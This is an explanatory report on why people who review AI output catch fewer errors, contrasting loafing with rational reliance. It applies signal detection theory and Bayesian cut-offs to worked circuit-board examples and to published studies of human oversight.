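# Loafing or rational reliance: why people check less beside reliable AI

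## Two explanations for checking less

People have long reviewed automated work. A machine does a job or makes a first inspection, and a person looks over the result before anyone acts on it. Factories run quality control this way, and hospitals, lenders and welfare offices use versions of it. New York's court system now offers judges a model rule requiring anyone who files a document prepared with AI to review it carefully first. All of these arrangements depend on the person catching the machine's mistakes. In this report, the *checker* is the person who reviews what an AI has produced or already inspected.

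People who check a reliable machine's work often catch fewer of its mistakes than they would alone. In a laboratory experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people who inspected circuit boards after a robot found on average 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites other studies in which people made less effort when an AI's predictions were confident.

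People may check less beside reliable AI because they slack off when something else is doing the work, or because they know that the machine seldom errs and that its errors matter little. In either case, they would miss more errors. Lijo (2026) makes this point in *Counting the Bandages* about an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants an AI model and a task deliberately chosen to lie just outside what the model did well. The consultants finished faster than a control group without the model, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The published data fit both explanations. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged, correctly, that a wrong answer in an experiment does little harm, in which case light checking was sensible.

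Watching people more closely does not necessarily help. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, found that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. But the researchers could not infer from behaviour alone how much most of these participants relied on the chatbot. Some had "checked" an answer by asking the same chatbot that gave it.

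### Loafing, rational reliance and complacency

*Loafing* means putting less effort into shared work than one would alone, because one's own contribution matters less or nobody sees it. Psychologists have studied it in human groups since the 1970s, usually as "social loafing". According to the research summarised in *Lean back or lean in?*, people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual share, when the task seems to have little value, when a co-worker performs well, and when their own input duplicates someone else's. A second inspection of the same goods meets several of these conditions. Cymek and Manzey demonstrated this in 2022 with two people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Once people in the second position had learned that the first person worked almost without error, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects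 than people who did the whole job alone.

Loafing may be even easier when an AI is in the first position. Someone who leaves the work to a human colleague risks the colleague's resentment and some loss of standing. *Collaborating with AI Agents* suggests that these social risks mostly disappear when the colleague is a machine, so people may delegate to it more readily.

On this explanation the trouble is motivation. The checker could do better, and would do better if the result were theirs alone.

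*Rational reliance* means checking only as much as is justified by the AI's error rate, the harm an uncaught error would do, and the time and effort checking takes. The checker is still motivated, but has correctly judged that a long look at every item isn't worthwhile. They accept in advance that they will miss some errors a longer look would have caught.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to these quantities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error became more salient. A person weighing effort against consequences would do this, but a loafer would behave in roughly the same way, since loafing shrinks when the task seems worth doing. The finding about reliable partners is also ambiguous. According to research on human teams, a co-worker who rarely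 errs reduces motivation, but such a co-worker also leaves fewer errors to find, which is a good reason to check less. The two explanations therefore predict most of the same behavior in ordinary conditions. They differ on what would happen if the checker's own contribution became more visible while the odds of an error, its consequences and the effort of checking stayed fixed. A loafer would then work harder, whereas someone already checking the right amount, given all the effort and consequences involved, would have no reason to.

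Loafing can also be rational, in a narrower sense. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example of a student group project with a shared grade and a professor who cannot observe who did what. A student who leaves the effort to the others may serve their own interests well at the expense of the project. The paper calls this "rational laziness". It is not rational reliance as defined above, because the harm from an uncaught error includes harm to other people, such as the customer who gets the faulty board, as well as to the inspector who passed it. A checker who ignores the harm to others has considered only how much checking is worth to themselves.

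A third term, *complacency*, appears often in accident reports and causes confusion. From here on, it means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires. Without such a standard, people may infer complacency from the fact that an operator missed something, which is circular, since even diligent inspectors miss things. This definition identifies a shortfall in monitoring but leaves its cause open. If an employer requires a full inspection of every item, a checker who does less is complacent by that rule, but may still be relying on the AI rationally if the rule requires more checking than the risks warrant.

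The cause of complacency is often less blameworthy than the word suggests. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The work that draws their attention away may be more useful. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for a failure that poor system design may have produced. The aviation safety site Aerossurance quotes their objection with approval in *Complacency*. It also reports a proposal by the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones to drop the label and ask instead how people perceived the risk and how much of it they were willing to tolerate. Loafing does not fit neatly under either risk perception or risk tolerance, but the proposal separates a checker who misjudges a risk from one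 who sees it accurately and accepts it.

### A thousand circuit boards

Suppose a factory produces 1,000 circuit boards, of which 100 are defective. An AI inspects all of them first. It flags 95 of the defective boards and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the board | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| AI does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

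A checker then receives the boards. About two in three of the 140 flagged boards are defective, so the checker has good reason to look for a defect in them. Among the 860 unflagged boards, only 5 are defective, which is 0.58%, or one in 172. The share of items that still contain an error after the AI has done its part is the *remaining base rate*. Here it is about seventeen times lower than the 10% an inspector working alone would face.

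Suppose this checker, working alone, would find 80 of the 100 defects, or one for every 12 or 13 boards. If they search the unflagged pile with the same care and skill, they can expect to find 4 of the 5 remaining defects, or one for every 215 boards. Now suppose they find only 2. Their success rate on the defects in front of them has halved, from 80% to 40%. But assuming they handle the flagged pile correctly, the factory ships 3 defective boards from the batch, compared with 20 if the checker had worked alone. Even if they never looked at the unflagged pile, it would ship only 5.

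None of this shows that the checker behaved well. There were two more defects to find, and a long, tedious search for them may be well worth doing if the boards go into medical devices, though probably not if they go into musical greetings cards. The success rate is halved in either case, and it would also be halved if the checker had simply stopped caring, so it doesn't show whether the checker was right to search less.

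There are three separate questions to ask about the checker who found 2 instead of 4. The first is whether their ability to see errors fell. Perhaps they skimmed, or looked at the boards without paying attention, so that a cracked component and a sound one no longer looked very different to them. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well a checker tells errors from sound items, regardless of how readily they report errors.

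Another possibility is that they saw defects just as well as before but became more reluctant to report them. A faint line on a board might be a scratch or a bit of dust. A scratch is a reasonable guess when one board in ten is defective, but dust is a much better guess when only one in 172 is. The *criterion*, written c, measures how much evidence the checker demands before reporting an error, and a higher value means fewer reports. A count of missed defects isn't enough to distinguish a raised criterion from lost sensitivity, because both reduce the *hit rate*, the share of real errors that the checker reports. Distinguishing them also requires the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound items that the checker wrongly reports as errors. A checker who has only become more reluctant will catch fewer defects but also raise fewer false alarms.

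The third question is whether the checker's effort was right for the stakes. The answer depends on what a defective board costs once it has left the factory and what a minute of inspection costs, so no measurement of the checker's sensitivity or caution can provide it. This is the only one of the three questions that bears directly on whether the checker did anything wrong. A fall in sensitivity doesn't prove loafing, because anyone who spends less time on each board will see less, even if they have an excellent reason for doing so.

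### What the answer changes in practice

How a manager should respond to the halved success rate depends on which explanation is true.

If the checker is loafing, the natural remedy is accountability. The factory can record who passed each board, pay for defects found, or have the checker commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict. The last of these is a cognitive forcing function. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists such functions, along with better incentives, as possible remedies when people lack the motivation to process the information in front of them. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. One possible reason is that a checker who passes all 860 unflagged boards without looking is right about 855 of them,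 so a manager who sees only the results will have trouble telling this checker from a conscientious one.

A checker can also misjudge the odds, trying to check the right amount but with the wrong error rate in mind. Aerossurance describes a railway crew near Doncaster who had a near miss with a train in 2015. They had walked back along the line that morning with trains running, nothing had happened, and so they did the same after lunch. The crew put it down to complacency, but they also treated one uneventful walk as strong evidence about a rare event, when it was very weak. Lijo deliberately produced a similar failure in an AI model acting as a reviewer. When he told it that the drafts contained errors ten times less often than they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. As Lijo acknowledges, an AI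 reviewer is no guide to how people behave. Still, the case shows that a false belief about the odds is enough to produce quick, careless-looking work, even when the effort of checking and the harm from a missed error stay the same.

The remedy for a false belief is information, such as the AI's measured accuracy on similar cases. The same information could easily backfire with a loafer, because learning that a partner rarely makes mistakes is one of the things that make people loaf.

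People often lack the information they need to rely on AI rationally. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI that bind or guide New York's lawyers, litigants and judges. These include the American Bar Association's guidance, which is quite close to the idea of rational reliance. Under that guidance, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may do less of it when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. To apply this, a lawyer would have to know how often a given tool fails at a given task, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. According to Williams, there is no adequate evidence on these points. The model rule instead requires a signature certifying that the review took place, with possible sanctions if it did not. This addresses loafing but gives little help to a conscientious lawyer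 who does not know how carefully to check.

If the checker's reliance is justified, there may be nothing to fix. Pressing them to inspect every unflagged board with full attention would catch two more defects per batch, but it would take hours they could have spent on other work. It may be better to divide the work differently, for example by having the checker concentrate on the 140 flagged boards and inspect only a sample of the rest.

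Sometimes people check less because of conditions their employer sets, rather than because of their own motives or beliefs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses such a case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review. Management had set targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, so employees who checked carefully fell behind on their targets.

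## Separating lost sensitivity from a shifted criterion

In the circuit-board experiment from *Lean back or lean in?*, the hit rate was 84% for people working alone and 66% for people working after a robot. Signal detection theory can help work out whether a drop like this comes from a poorer ability to see errors or a greater reluctance to report them. Statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, such as a quiet tone, in background noise. Researchers have since applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and the checking of AI.

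### Evidence and cut-offs

The theory starts from the fact that evidence is noisy. A checker inspecting a circuit board forms an impression of how faulty it looks. Defective boards usually look worse than sound ones, but dust on a sound board can resemble a crack, and a real crack can be almost invisible. Suppose each impression gets a score, which is higher the more faulty the board looks. The scores of the sound boards form one bell-shaped curve, and the scores of the defective boards form another, further to the right. The curves overlap, so a board that scores in the overlap could be sound or defective.

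The checker still has to decide about every board, so they choose a cut-off and report any board that scores above it. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Checker reports an error | Checker passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | Hit | Miss |
| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of the defective boards' curve above the cut-off, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of the sound boards' curve above it. A checker can always raise H by lowering the cut-off, but this raises F too. To raise H without raising F, they have to move the curves further apart, for instance by looking longer or using a better magnifying glass.

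Two formulas turn H and F into measures of sensitivity and criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the checker is guessing, and *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a d′ of 5 as near perfect. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. It is positive when the checker demands more evidence than a cut-off at the midpoint would require, and negative when they demand less. Both definitions assume that the curves are normal and equally wide. *Calculation of signal detection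 theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the calculations in detail. The first definition of c in Bartlett and McCarley's archived manuscript has a minus sign where the plus belongs, which would make c always equal to −½d′ and so give no information beyond d′ itself.

### Three checkers

Suppose Ruth inspects boards alone, while Omar and Ines inspect boards that an AI has already checked. All three would get the same results if they worked alone. The hit rates below match the averages in the circuit-board experiment, but the false alarm rates are invented.

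| Checker | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, alone | .84 | .16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Omar, beside the AI | .66 | .05 | 0.41 | −1.64 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Ines, beside the AI | .66 | .34 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.8 | 0 |

Omar and Ines miss the same share of defects. Omar's two curves are still about two standard deviations apart, so he can tell defective boards from sound ones as well as Ruth can. But he has moved his cut-off 0.6 standard deviations to the right, so he passes some boards that Ruth would have reported. Ines has kept her cut-off midway between her curves, but the curves have moved closer together, so she now confuses sound and defective boards much more often.

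A factory manager would quickly notice the difference between Omar and Ines. The AI in the earlier example left 855 sound boards unflagged. At their false alarm rates, Ruth would pull about 137 of these off the line, Omar about 43 and Ines about 291. Asking Omar to be more suspicious would recover the lost hits but cause more false alarms. Ines already pulls a third of the sound boards, and more suspicion would raise that share. She needs more time, better light or a reason to look harder.

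A study that records only hits cannot distinguish Omar from Ines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one piece of student work that came with a deliberately wrong score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an AI had. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers who believed the score came from an AI gave marks 22% further from the fair mark. They may have been worse at noticing an AI's mistake, or they may have noticed it and been reluctant to overrule it. Reluctance seems more likely, because the exercise labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, which made the fair score easy to work out. But no teacher saw a correct score, so there were no false alarms to count, and the researchers could not calculate d′ or c.

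### Why neither change proves loafing

Lost sensitivity and a raised criterion can each be justified or unjustified, so neither is enough on its own to distinguish loafing from rational reliance. This is true even though Ines seems to have stopped trying and Omar seems to have adjusted to the odds.

| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | The checker spends ten seconds on each board instead of a minute, because few defects remain and the boards go into greetings cards. | The checker does the same with boards for medical devices, because nobody will know who passed them. |
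| Higher criterion | The checker wants clearer evidence before pulling an unflagged board, because only one in 172 is defective. | The checker passes a board with a likely crack, because disagreeing with the AI means filling in a form. |

Reporting an error often takes work, such as filling in a form, and a checker can avoid that work by requiring more evidence before reporting anything. If they would have filled in the form when working alone, they are loafing, even though their sensitivity (d′) has not changed.

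The criterion can also move too little. Among the unflagged boards, Omar would pull about 33 sound ones for every defective one if he used Ruth's cut-off, compared with about 13 using his own. Either ratio could be too high or too low, depending on what it costs to retest a sound board and to ship a bad one. In earlier experiments that Bartlett and McCarley cite, people shifted their criterion in the right direction after an automated aid's verdict, but by less than they ideally should have.

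People can also check less by not looking at some of the boards. Suppose Paul inspects as well as Ruth but passes about one board in five without looking at it. He finds 84% of the defects in the 79% of boards he inspects, so his hit rate is .66, the same as Omar's and Ines's. His false alarm rate also falls, to about .13. The formulas give a d′ of 1.6 and a c of 0.4. By these measures, Paul seems less able to see defects and more reluctant to report them, though neither is true of the boards he inspected. A log of which boards he opened would show that he had skipped some.

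Bartlett and McCarley point out that if people tend to agree with an automated aid, for whatever reason, their criterion will seem to depend on its verdict. These people may be weighing the evidence against a different cut-off, or they may sometimes just adopt the aid's answer. A change in the criterion, c, is therefore weak evidence that a checker has thought about the odds.

### Limits of the measurements

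The biggest practical obstacle is that a reliable AI leaves few errors to find. With only five defects per person, as in the circuit-board experiment, luck has a large effect on each person's measured hit rate. Someone whose true hit rate is 84% will find all five about 42% of the time, and someone whose true hit rate is 66% will still find all five about 13% of the time.

The formula also fails when a checker finds every defect or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. A checker who finds all five defects then has a hit rate of 5.5/6, or .92, and one who finds four has a hit rate of 4.5/6, or .75. This keeps d′ finite, but a single missed defect lowers it by 0.7, more than half the difference between Ruth and Ines.

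An experimenter could plant more errors, but then the AI would be less reliable and people might check it differently. Keeping errors rare would require a very long experiment. At the factory's rate of one defect per 172 unflagged boards, each person would have to inspect about 3,440 boards to encounter 20 defects.

False alarms can also be too rare to reveal a shifted criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss this problem in research on vigilance, where people watch for rare targets over long periods and their hit rate tends to decline. If people raise almost no false alarms at the start, a stricter criterion lowers their hit rate but can barely reduce their false alarms. The results then look like a loss of sensitivity, which is how many researchers have interpreted the decline.

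Suppose a checker inspects 50 defect-free boards without a false alarm, and does so again after their hit rate has dropped from .84 to .66. If the researcher enters the false alarm rate as .01 both times to avoid a zero, d′ appears to fall from 3.3 to 2.7, as if the checker had lost sensitivity. But if the checker had just become stricter, their true false alarm rate would have dropped from .01 to about .002, and 50 boards are far too few to detect that change. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest changing the task so that people start out more willing to report a target and make enough false alarms to measure.

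The assumption of equally wide curves can fail too. Some defective boards have a snapped component and others a hairline crack, so their scores may vary more than those of sound boards. In that case, d′ changes whenever the cut-off moves. Suppose the defective boards' curve is 1.5 times as wide as the sound boards' curve, and the peaks are two of the sound boards' standard deviations apart. A cut-off one standard deviation above the sound boards' peak gives a d′ of 1.7. Raising it to 1.6 standard deviations gives a d′ of 1.9. The checker seems to have become better at seeing defects, but they only need stronger evidence before flagging a board.

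Confidence ratings help with this. The checker rates each board from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly defective). The researcher then calculates H and F as if the checker had reported only the boards rated 6, then those rated 5 or 6, and so on down the scale. Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen defective board gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. This measure doesn't require the distributions for sound and defective boards to have equal widths, but there must be enough defects to trace the curve.

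With so few errors per person, researchers may want to pool everyone's results, but this can understate sensitivity when people have different criteria. For example, two checkers might both have a d′ of 2. One is eager to report errors (c = −1) and has an H of .98 and an F of .50. The other is strict (c = 1) and has an H of .50 and an F of .02. Their average H is .74 and their average F is .26, which gives a d′ of 1.3, lower than either checker's own. A criterion that shifts from board to board can lower one person's measured d′ in the same way, so an inconsistent checker can be mistaken for one who sees poorly. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* addresses this problem.

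Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used a hierarchical model instead of simple pooling. It estimates a separate d′ and c for each person, assuming that people's values cluster around a group average. When someone has few informative trials, their estimates depend more on that average and are less certain. This makes better use of scarce errors, but it can't make up for having almost none.

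### Human oversight of inaccurate and unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for the human oversight that laws and guidelines increasingly require for high-risk AI. They argue that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs. Overseers can fail because they cannot tell bad outputs from good ones, or because they need too much evidence before they report an error. They also give examples of how the task, the AI system and the overseer's characteristics may affect sensitivity and the readiness to report.

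Applying the theory to inaccurate outputs is straightforward as long as someone can establish the right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. For unfair outputs, Langer and colleagues point out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can say which reports are hits and which are false alarms. The choice is contentious. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that there are several definitions of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

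An overseer's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the standard used to decide which decisions are unfair. Suppose an overseer reviews 200 lending decisions by an AI and reports 90 of them as unfair. Under one standard, 100 of the decisions are unfair, and the reports include 80 hits and 10 false alarms, for a d′ of 2.1. Under another, 100 decisions are also unfair, but not all the same ones, so the same reports include 50 hits and 40 false alarms, and d′ is only 0.3. A low score may just mean that the overseer and the researcher disagree about what is fair.

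Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) extend the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describing overseers as gathering cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. To succeed, overseers must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. If the system hides the cues or delivers them late, the overseer's sensitivity will be low however hard they try. Gaube and colleagues also observe that intervening takes authority, skill and willingness. This complicates measuring c, because if a researcher counts only interventions, an overseer who sees an error but lacks permission to correct it will appear to have a very high criterion.

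Later experiments have tested parts of this approach, but usually with something other than an AI error as the signal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation. The recommendations lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on how the AI presented them, so people accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, even though people who saw a bare recommendation took 29 seconds per decision on average, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence. Each person made only 20 judgements, though, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of sensitivity.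 And since the signal was a theme, the change in c doesn't measure how ready people were to report the AI's mistakes.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did use errors as the signal in *Beyond Accuracy*, but their checkers were AI models. Some of these models rejected more correct work when it came with a longer account of how another model had produced it, while still catching nearly every error.

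Peters and Scharlau's experiment comes closer to human checking. They had 131 people sort pictures into two categories, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the beginning and end, but its accuracy fell as low as 45% in between. Average d′ for telling the two categories apart was 0.95 without advice, 2.46 when the advice was correct, and 0.28 when it was incorrect.

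Those values measure how well people classified the pictures, but the paper's counts also show how well they separated good advice from bad. Participants rejected 55% of the incorrect advice and 14% of the correct advice. If each rejection counts as a report of an AI error, d′ is about 1.2 and c about 0.5. People could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, and they leaned towards accepting advice, which was reasonable to some degree because about 80% of it was correct. This calculation pools all the participants, so it probably understates their individual sensitivity.

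*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in much the same way but reverses the sign, so a negative c means a tendency to accept advice. Anyone comparing such studies has to check what each one treats as the signal, because a "liberal" checker may be quick to report errors in one study and quick to accept them in another.

A recent medical experiment shows how hard it is to design a test that yields both measures. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians, including final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.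 Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these initial answers did not decline significantly. In that group, at least, the decline came from physicians giving up correct answers when the AI disagreed, not from careless listening.

Schlicker and colleagues report the percentage of correct answers rather than d′ and c, and their design would have made it hard to calculate either for the AI's errors. The first block contained only one AI error, so each physician's hit rate could only be 0 or 100%. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so physicians could classify a recording correctly only by overruling it. The 58% is therefore a hit rate for AI errors. But the block had no correct AI answers to reject by mistake, so there is no matching false alarm rate.

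## Where the criterion should move once the AI has checked

Omar, who inspects boards beside an AI, has set his cut-off 0.6 standard deviations higher than Ruth, who works alone. Whether that difference is too large or too small depends on how many defects the AI leaves behind and how serious each kind of mistake is. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the ideal cut-off from these quantities.

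### Deriving the cut-off

Let p be the share of defective boards in the checker's pile. The checker looks at a board and forms an impression of it. Some impressions are more common among defective boards than among sound ones, and the ratio of the two frequencies is the *likelihood ratio*, L. If 18% of defective boards and 2% of sound boards give a certain impression, its L is 9. By Bayes' rule,

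odds that the board is defective = [p/(1 − p)] × L

Reporting a sound board has a cost, such as a retest. Passing a defective one has another cost, usually a larger one. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Reporting is then cheaper on average whenever the odds of a defect, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. So the checker should report an error when L is greater than β, where

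β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When an inspector works alone, one board in ten is defective, so the odds that the board with an L of 9 is defective are 1 to 9 before the inspector looks and even afterward. If the board comes from the pile the AI left unflagged, the odds start at 1 to 171, and the same impression raises them only to 1 to 19, a 5% chance of a defect.

The position of β on the checker's scale of evidence is the natural logarithm of β divided by the checker's sensitivity: c = ln β / d′. This holds when the two bell curves are equally wide. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a recent experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the same conversion for equal costs. For a checker with a d′ of 2, the ideal settings are as follows.

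| Pile and costs | β | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 boards, equal costs | 9 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 860 unflagged boards, equal costs | 171 | 2.57 | 6% | 0.02% |
| All 1,000 boards, a miss costs 50 times as much | 0.18 | −0.86 | 97% | 44% |
| 860 unflagged boards, a miss costs 50 times as much | 3.42 | 0.61 | 65% | 5.3% |

With equal costs, the ideal hit rate drops from 46% to 6%, so an ideal checker would find, on average, 0.3 of the five defects in the unflagged pile. Someone watching would probably think this checker had given up, even though sensitivity (d′) is 2 in every row.

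Few factories would treat a retest and a shipped defect as equally bad. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the ideal hit rate falls from 97% for someone working alone to 65% for someone checking after the AI. Omar's settings almost exactly match those in the last row, so his cut-off is right at that cost ratio. Ruth's cut-off, with a c of 0, would be right for someone working alone if a miss cost nine times as much as a false alarm. If the two work for the same factory, they can't both be right. At a cost ratio of 50, Ruth flags items too readily. At a ratio of 9, Omar does too, because his c should be 1.47 and his hit rate only 32%.

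The costs determine where the cut-off should start, but not how far it should move. This AI passes 95% of sound boards and 5% of defective ones, so a pass multiplies β by 19. For a checker with a d′ of 2, the cut-off should therefore move by (ln 19)/2, or 1.47. Omar moved about 40% of that distance from Ruth's cut-off.

These figures assume that the defects the AI missed are no harder for the checker to see than other defects, and that the sound boards it passed look like any other sound boards. If the AI tends to miss the faint cracks that people miss too, the checker's d′ in the unflagged pile will be below 2 and the figures will change. The checker also needs a fairly accurate estimate of p, which is hard to get when nobody knows what the AI has missed.

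### One cut-off after a yes, another after a no

When an AI flags some boards and passes others, the checker has two piles with different base rates of faults. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) described the ideal way to handle them in their *contingent criterion* model. After the machine gives its verdict, the person examines the item and applies a stricter cut-off for calling it faulty if the machine passed it than if the machine flagged it. Sorkin and Woods analysed the same kind of arrangement in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), with automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms in mind.

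The hit rate of the person and machine together is a weighted average:

team hit rate = (AI's hit rate × person's hit rate after a yes) + (AI's miss rate × person's hit rate after a no)

The team's false alarm rate has the same form, with the AI's false alarm rate and correct rejection rate as the weights.

In the factory, 95 of the 140 flagged boards are defective. With equal costs, β for that pile is 45/95, or 0.47, and the ideal c is −0.37. The checker should report 92% of the defective boards there and 27% of the sound ones. Over the whole batch, an ideal checker working alone would make about 70 mistakes (misses plus false alarms), and the AI alone makes 50. A checker who uses the AI's verdicts and the ideal cut-off for each pile makes about 25.

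Nearly all of the improvement over the AI alone comes from the flagged pile, where the checker clears 33 of the 45 sound boards but also passes 8 defective ones. In the unflagged pile, the ideal checker reduces the expected number of mistakes by only about 0.14. But if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the checker should report almost every flagged board, and most of the benefit of checking comes from the unflagged pile.

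### People move about half as far as they should

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to this ideal in three experiments with 113 participants, most of them young adults. Participants saw small images of blue and orange dots and said which colour was more common. The colours were nearly balanced, since each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practising both ways, participants did 100 trials alone and 100 with an automated aid. The aid was right 93% of the time, and participants knew this from the instructions. Its judgment appeared just before the image, and the image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

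In the first experiment, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. The second left this number out. The third restored it and added a score that rose five points for each correct answer and fell five for each mistake.

The aid raised d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, or by 0.54 when Bartlett and McCarley pooled the data. But much more improvement was possible. They compared people's results with the d′ that seven strategies would have produced.

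| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average one's own evidence with the aid's, giving the better source more weight | 1.00 |
| Average the two equally | 0.92 |
| Use the ideal cut-off after each verdict | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid would | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is more accurate | 0.29 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
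| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The fifth strategy usually amounts to copying the aid. With the aid's help, people were right on about 90% of trials, but a typical participant would have scored higher by copying it without looking at the images. This is roughly the reverse of loafing, because people did extra work and then gave their own judgments too much weight.

The sixth strategy came closest to the actual d′, but people can't have been using it, because their answers depended far less on the aid's verdict than that strategy would require. Bartlett and McCarley therefore estimated where people had placed their cut-offs. If "orange" counts as a yes, the ideal c was −1.19 when the aid's verdict was orange and +1.19 when it was blue. People's average cut-offs were −0.54 and +0.60, which put them 1.14 apart, a little under half the ideal distance of 2.38.

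People were told how accurate the aid was and got feedback on every trial, so ignorance of its accuracy can't easily explain this. Keeping score in the third experiment made no clear difference either, although the points were a weak incentive because they couldn't be exchanged for anything. People also seem to have ignored the aid's ratings of its own evidence, since they did no better with them than without. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have been avoiding the effort of taking in and remembering the number. The same people may therefore have trusted their own eyes too much and been too lazy to read the aid's whole message.

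Researchers call this pattern "sluggish beta". In signal detection tasks, with or without automated aids, people adjust their criterion less than they should when signals become rarer or the payoffs change. In the factory, a checker who did this would report too many of the unflagged boards. Suppose a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and the checker starts from the ideal criterion for working alone. The table gives the expected results for the 860 unflagged boards, counting the cost of one false alarm as 1.

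| Checker's cut-off | Defects found, of 5 | Sound boards pulled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it was | 4.8 | 379 | 387 |
| Moves half of the ideal distance | 4.3 | 162 | 195 |
| Moves the full distance | 3.2 | 45 | 133 |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Moving the criterion halfway to the ideal captures about three-quarters of the available saving. A checker who does this also finds one more defect than the ideal checker, so a manager who counts only missed defects would prefer the halfway checker. Leaving the criterion where it was would be worse than not checking the pile at all.

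### Why a better aid makes the shortfall bigger

How far the ideal cut-offs sit from the midpoint depends on how accurate the aid is. For someone with a d′ of 2 who sees equal numbers of signals and non-signals, they are 0.2 either side of the midpoint when the aid is right 60% of the time, 0.9 when it is right 85% of the time, and 1.6 when it is right 96% of the time. A person who always makes the same modest adjustment will therefore be close to ideal with the 60% aid but adjust far too little with the 96% one.

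In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) found this pattern when they tested aids with those three levels of accuracy. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, and the 60% aid did not. But people used the two better aids very inefficiently, while they used the 60% aid nearly as well as possible, since the right way to use it was to give it little weight.

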